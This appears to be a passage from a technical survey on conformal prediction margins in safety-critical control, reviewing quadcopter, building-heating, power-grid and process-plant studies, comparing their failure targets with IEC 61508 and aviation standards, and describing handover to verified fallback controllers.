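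A simulation shows why the region is used for an alarm instead of being added to the ordinary controller's constraints. The original controller hit unmarked obstacles in 52% of flights. Collisions fell to 6% of 50 flights with the alarm and backup, but only to 36% with the region as a constraint. The constraint changed the flights and pushed them up against the region's edge, where collisions were more likely. The alarm leaves the original policy alone until it sounds, so the calibration still applies up to that moment, but the theorem doesn't cover what happens afterwards.

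For the hardware test, people watched 100 simulated flights and stopped 52 that looked unsafe, for example because the quadcopter went under a table or through a ladder. Feldman and colleagues set the alarm to miss at most 9.6% of unsafe flights, which is about 5% of all flights. They then flew the real quadcopter five times on each of six routes.

The test is useful evidence that the system works on a real quadcopter, but Feldman and colleagues don't report how many of these 30 flights were unsafe, so there is no failure rate to compare with the target. They also flew the original controller only in simulation. The real flights mostly stayed below the alarm threshold but occasionally crossed it, while the simulated flights with the backup never did. Feldman and colleagues attribute this to differences between the simulator and the aircraft.

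### Heating and cooling an occupied building

The longest hardware test is in *Disturbance-Adaptive Data-Driven Predictive Control* (Shi, Salzmann and Jones, 2024), which controlled the heat pump of a 600 m² lecture hall in Lausanne for 76 days while people were using the hall. The controller had to keep the indoor temperature, averaged over four sensors, between 21 °C and 25 °C, with wider limits outside working hours in some of the tests.

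Every 15 minutes the controller predicts the next six hours by combining recorded stretches of past operation. Shi and colleagues collected ten days of data under the building's default thermostat for each mode, heating and cooling. They used five days to build the predictor and five for calibration, and the calibration days gave 446 prediction errors for each step of the horizon. The controller uses the quantile of the errors at each step to tighten both temperature limits.

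Consecutive errors from one building are not exchangeable, so these margins have no conformal guarantee by themselves. The guarantee comes from an adaptive rule like those in the previous section. The rule lowers the working level after each step in which the room is actually too warm or too cold, and raises it after every other step. If the level reaches zero, or the temperature leaves a much wider band of 15 °C to 30 °C, the default thermostat takes over.

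The proof assumes that the thermostat, left in charge for at least K steps, keeps violations at or below the target on average. With a starting level of zero, the share of violations after t steps is then at most

α + (1 − α)(K + 1)/t.

If the thermostat needs three hours (K = 12) and α = 0.05, the second term is below two percentage points after a week. Shi and colleagues don't measure K, but they argue that a heating system designed with enough capacity will satisfy the assumption, which seems reasonable for a lecture hall.

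They compared three short periods with similar summer weather:

| Controller | Length | Time outside the limits | Average energy use per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target α = 0.05 | 6 days | 5.0% | 1.67 kWh |
| Target α = 0.1 | 5 days | 8.3% | 1.59 kWh |
| Default thermostat | 4 days | 0% | 2.10 kWh |

The violations match the targets well. However, little of the energy saving of about 20% comes from conformal prediction. The default thermostat cools to around 23 °C although 25 °C is allowed, so almost any controller that uses the permitted range would save energy.

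The two effects are easier to separate in the simulations. In a simulated house, the predictive controller without a margin used 68.0% of the default controller's energy but broke the limit 19.9% of the time. With a margin and a 5% target, it used 69.9% and broke the limit 4.5% of the time. The margin therefore prevented most violations and raised energy use by about two percentage points.

A rule that lets a room be too warm for five percent of the week allows more than eight hours, whether the room is half a degree too warm or five degrees. Occupants may accept half a degree for that long, but not five. *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* (2026) instead limits the product of deviation and duration, and includes a field demonstration. Its margin can come from conformal prediction or from engineering experience.

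### Frequency control in a simulated power grid

The evidence for power grids comes from simulation. *Koopman-Corrected DeePC with Conformal Safety Certificates for Transient Frequency Control* (Taghieh and Park, 2026) uses a standard test network with three generators. After a short circuit, the generators speed up, and the controller adjusts the power at each one to keep its frequency within 0.5 Hz of nominal. The controller's linear model comes from data on the intact network, so if a power line then drops out, the model no longer matches the grid.

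A neural network reads the last 15 measurements and estimates how large the prediction errors will be. The score for a run is the largest ratio of actual to estimated error over all times, generators and the next four prediction steps. Taghieh and Park used 41 calibration runs and a 95% target, so q is the 40th smallest score. The controller issues a certificate for the next reading only if the margin fits inside the 0.5 Hz band and the plan satisfies every tightened constraint. In 42 test runs, mostly short circuits, the results were:

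| Controller | Typical margin | Runs fully covered | Moments certified | Readings outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | – | – | 545 |
| Corrected prediction | none | – | – | 313 |
| Corrected, constant margin | 1.42 Hz | 42 | 0% | 378 |
| Corrected, learned margin | 0.45 Hz | 38 | 47% | 356 |

Four misses in 42 runs are more than expected from the target, but would happen by chance about 19% of the time. None occurred at a certified moment. The constant margin was wider than the band for two of the three generators, so it could never certify anything.

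The margins made violations more frequent than the corrected prediction alone did. During a fault, the controller often can't satisfy a tightened constraint, so it relaxes the constraint at a penalty. The same relaxation applies to all three generators, so relaxing the limit for one also loosens it for another that is swinging dangerously. The benefit of the margins in this study is that they indicate when the controller's prediction can be trusted.

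Taghieh and Park measured the model's largest errors on the intact network and used them to calculate a worst-case bound on the prediction error. For predictions one step ahead, this bound held throughout only 15 of the 42 test runs, compared with 39 for the learned margin, because faults caused larger errors than any measured on the intact network.

The certificates failed when the simulation left the calibration distribution. In one extra test, a short circuit permanently disconnected a line. The calibration runs had disconnected that line only briefly or without a fault. Four consecutive certified moments were followed by readings up to 0.14 Hz outside the band. The margin was about 0.1 Hz, but the error reached 0.25 Hz. The controller also could not yet run on a real grid, because it needs about a second to compute each action and the grid simulation requires one every 19 milliseconds.

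### Paper mills, insulin pumps and road vehicles

*DEPLOY-RL* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a process plant, but again in simulation. It uses a digital twin (a detailed simulation matched to production data) of a papermaking line with 18 sensors and three actuators. Over eight hours, the sheet's weight per area must stay within 2% of its target and its moisture within 1.5%. *DEPLOY-RL* uses the quantile to decide whether to put a learned policy into service or keep a conventional controller, rather than to tighten these limits.

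The method bounds the probability that the policy is deployed and then fails, by default at 10%. The failure rate among the cases it approves can be higher than this bound, as with missions for which the margin leaves no plan. The calibration conditions are 70% normal and 30% stressful, and the guarantee applies only to that mixture.

For insulin delivery, the closest work is *CHoKI-based MPC for blood glucose regulation in Artificial Pancreas* (2024). Its controller aims to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL and tightens outer limits of 55 and 300 mg/dL to allow for prediction errors. The margin comes from a different data-based error bound, so the paper supports constraint tightening in medicine but not conformal prediction. A conformal version would have to handle meals, illness and exercise, which change a patient's prediction errors from week to week. If it were calibrated on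 data from many patients, the guarantee could hold even if failures were concentrated in a few of them.

The evidence for road vehicles also comes from simulations, including the intersection test in CARLA. A trial with a real car and real pedestrians who react to it would test the most important assumption in this setting.

### What safety standards ask for

The targets in these studies range from 85% to 97.5%. Safety standards for machines that can kill people are far stricter. European and American certification guidance for large aeroplanes limits the average probability of a catastrophic failure condition to about one in a billion per flight hour. The industrial standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels, which for continuously operating functions range from one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours to one in a billion hours. For functions needed only occasionally, such as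 an emergency shutdown, the loosest limit is one failure in ten demands.

The minimum-sample formula gives the amount of data needed for each of these rates. Each calibration run in the table is one hour of operation, except in the first row, where it is one demand. The last column shows the amount needed for 95% confidence in the margin actually computed.

| Tolerated failure rate | Where it applies | Minimum runs | Minimum runs, 95% confidence |
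|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | IEC 61508, occasional use, loosest limit | 9 | 29 |
| 1 in 100,000 | IEC 61508, continuous use, loosest limit | 99,999 | about 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | IEC 61508, continuous use, boundary of levels 1 and 2 | 999,999 | about 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | Catastrophic failures of large aeroplanes | 999,999,999 | about 3 billion |

One machine would have to run continuously for 114 years to collect a million hours of data. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, would collect a million hours in ten days but would need 27 years to collect a billion. By then the cars, roads and software would have changed, and a target that strict leaves almost no room for distribution shift.

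The published studies fall far short of this. Taghieh and Park's 41 runs can't support a failure level below one in 42. At the 99% confidence that Dixit and colleagues chose, 400 rooms support a failure level no lower than about one in 87.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to conformal prediction, since many errors above the margin do no harm. If only one in a hundred were harmful, a miscoverage level of one in 10,000 would be enough to limit accidents to one in a million runs. But somebody would have to show that this fraction holds, including in conditions that are rare in the data. Under the standards, engineers are also expected to rely on redundant parts, strict development procedures and analysis of how failures combine, rather than prove such rates by testing software alone. A conformal margin would be one component of such a design.

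### Handing over to a verified fallback

One way to close the gap is to pair the learned controller with a simpler fallback controller whose safety engineers can verify separately. The fallback should take over when no plan satisfies the tightened constraint, or when the machine comes close to a hard limit, regardless of the predictions. The lecture hall's controller has a trigger similar to the second, handing over when the temperature leaves its wider band. It also hands over after too many past violations, rather than when it can't find a plan.

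The handover must happen while the fallback can still succeed. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) builds its method around this deadline. Engineers first certify a recovery mode that returns the robot to a reference path from any state inside a certain "tube" without leaving the safe set. During operation, the performance controller runs unmodified while a monitor computes the latest certified switching time, and the system switches to the recovery mode before then. Only the recovery mode needs an accurate model, so the performance controller can be a neural network that nobody fully understands.

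The certificate in that paper is deterministic, but a conformal margin can sit beside it. Suppose the battery's fallback runs the pump at full flow and limits the motor's power. Engineers have shown, using worst-case heat and sensor delays, that it keeps the pack at or below 45 °C if it takes over at 43.5 °C or lower. The learned controller then plans for

ŷ + q ≤ 43.5.

With q = 1.8 °C, the controller plans to a limit of 41.7 °C. If no coolant flow meets that limit, the fallback takes over immediately, while the pack is still cool enough. If the network's error exceeds q, the pack may reach 43.5 °C mid-interval, and a simple temperature switch that doesn't rely on the network then hands control to the fallback.

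In this design, a miss leads to an unplanned handover and reduced power rather than an overheated pack. The miscoverage level α limits how often drivers experience that, so an α of 10% or 1% may be acceptable and 99 calibration intervals may be enough. The drawback is an extra 1.5 °C of caution. The evidence for the 45 °C limit now has to come from verifying the fallback, which is possible because the fallback is simple.

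Before it executes a command, the robot planner *SCRAMPPI* (2026) predicts the next state and checks that a recovery manoeuvre would still be feasible from there. A failed check starts the recovery only if the designer has made it a trigger for that task. Once recovery starts, the time allowed for it counts down without restarting at each control update, so the controller can't postpone reaching safety indefinitely.

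*CoCoNav* (2026), a conformal planner for robots in crowds, tests a few alternatives when its normal plan fails. These are holding, slowing down and braking, either straight or while turning, and the planner chooses among those that pass. If none does, the robot brakes anyway and records that it had no certified action. Braking is probably the best available choice, but a stationary robot in a crowd can still be hit. For a car on a motorway or an aircraft in flight, it is even harder to find a state in which doing nothing is safe.

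If the network's errors cause a handover in 1% of intervals and the fallback fails in one of every 10,000 of those handovers, the pack overheats through this route in one interval in a million. The fallback's failure rate has to be its rate in the situations that cause handovers, because the same fault can affect both layers. A blocked coolant line makes the pack hotter than the network predicts and also weakens the fallback, which depends on the same coolant. A thermometer that reads 2 °C low delays the temperature switch until the pack is really at 45.5 °C, which is already over the limit. A second thermometer and a power limit that works without the pump would remove these two shared causes.
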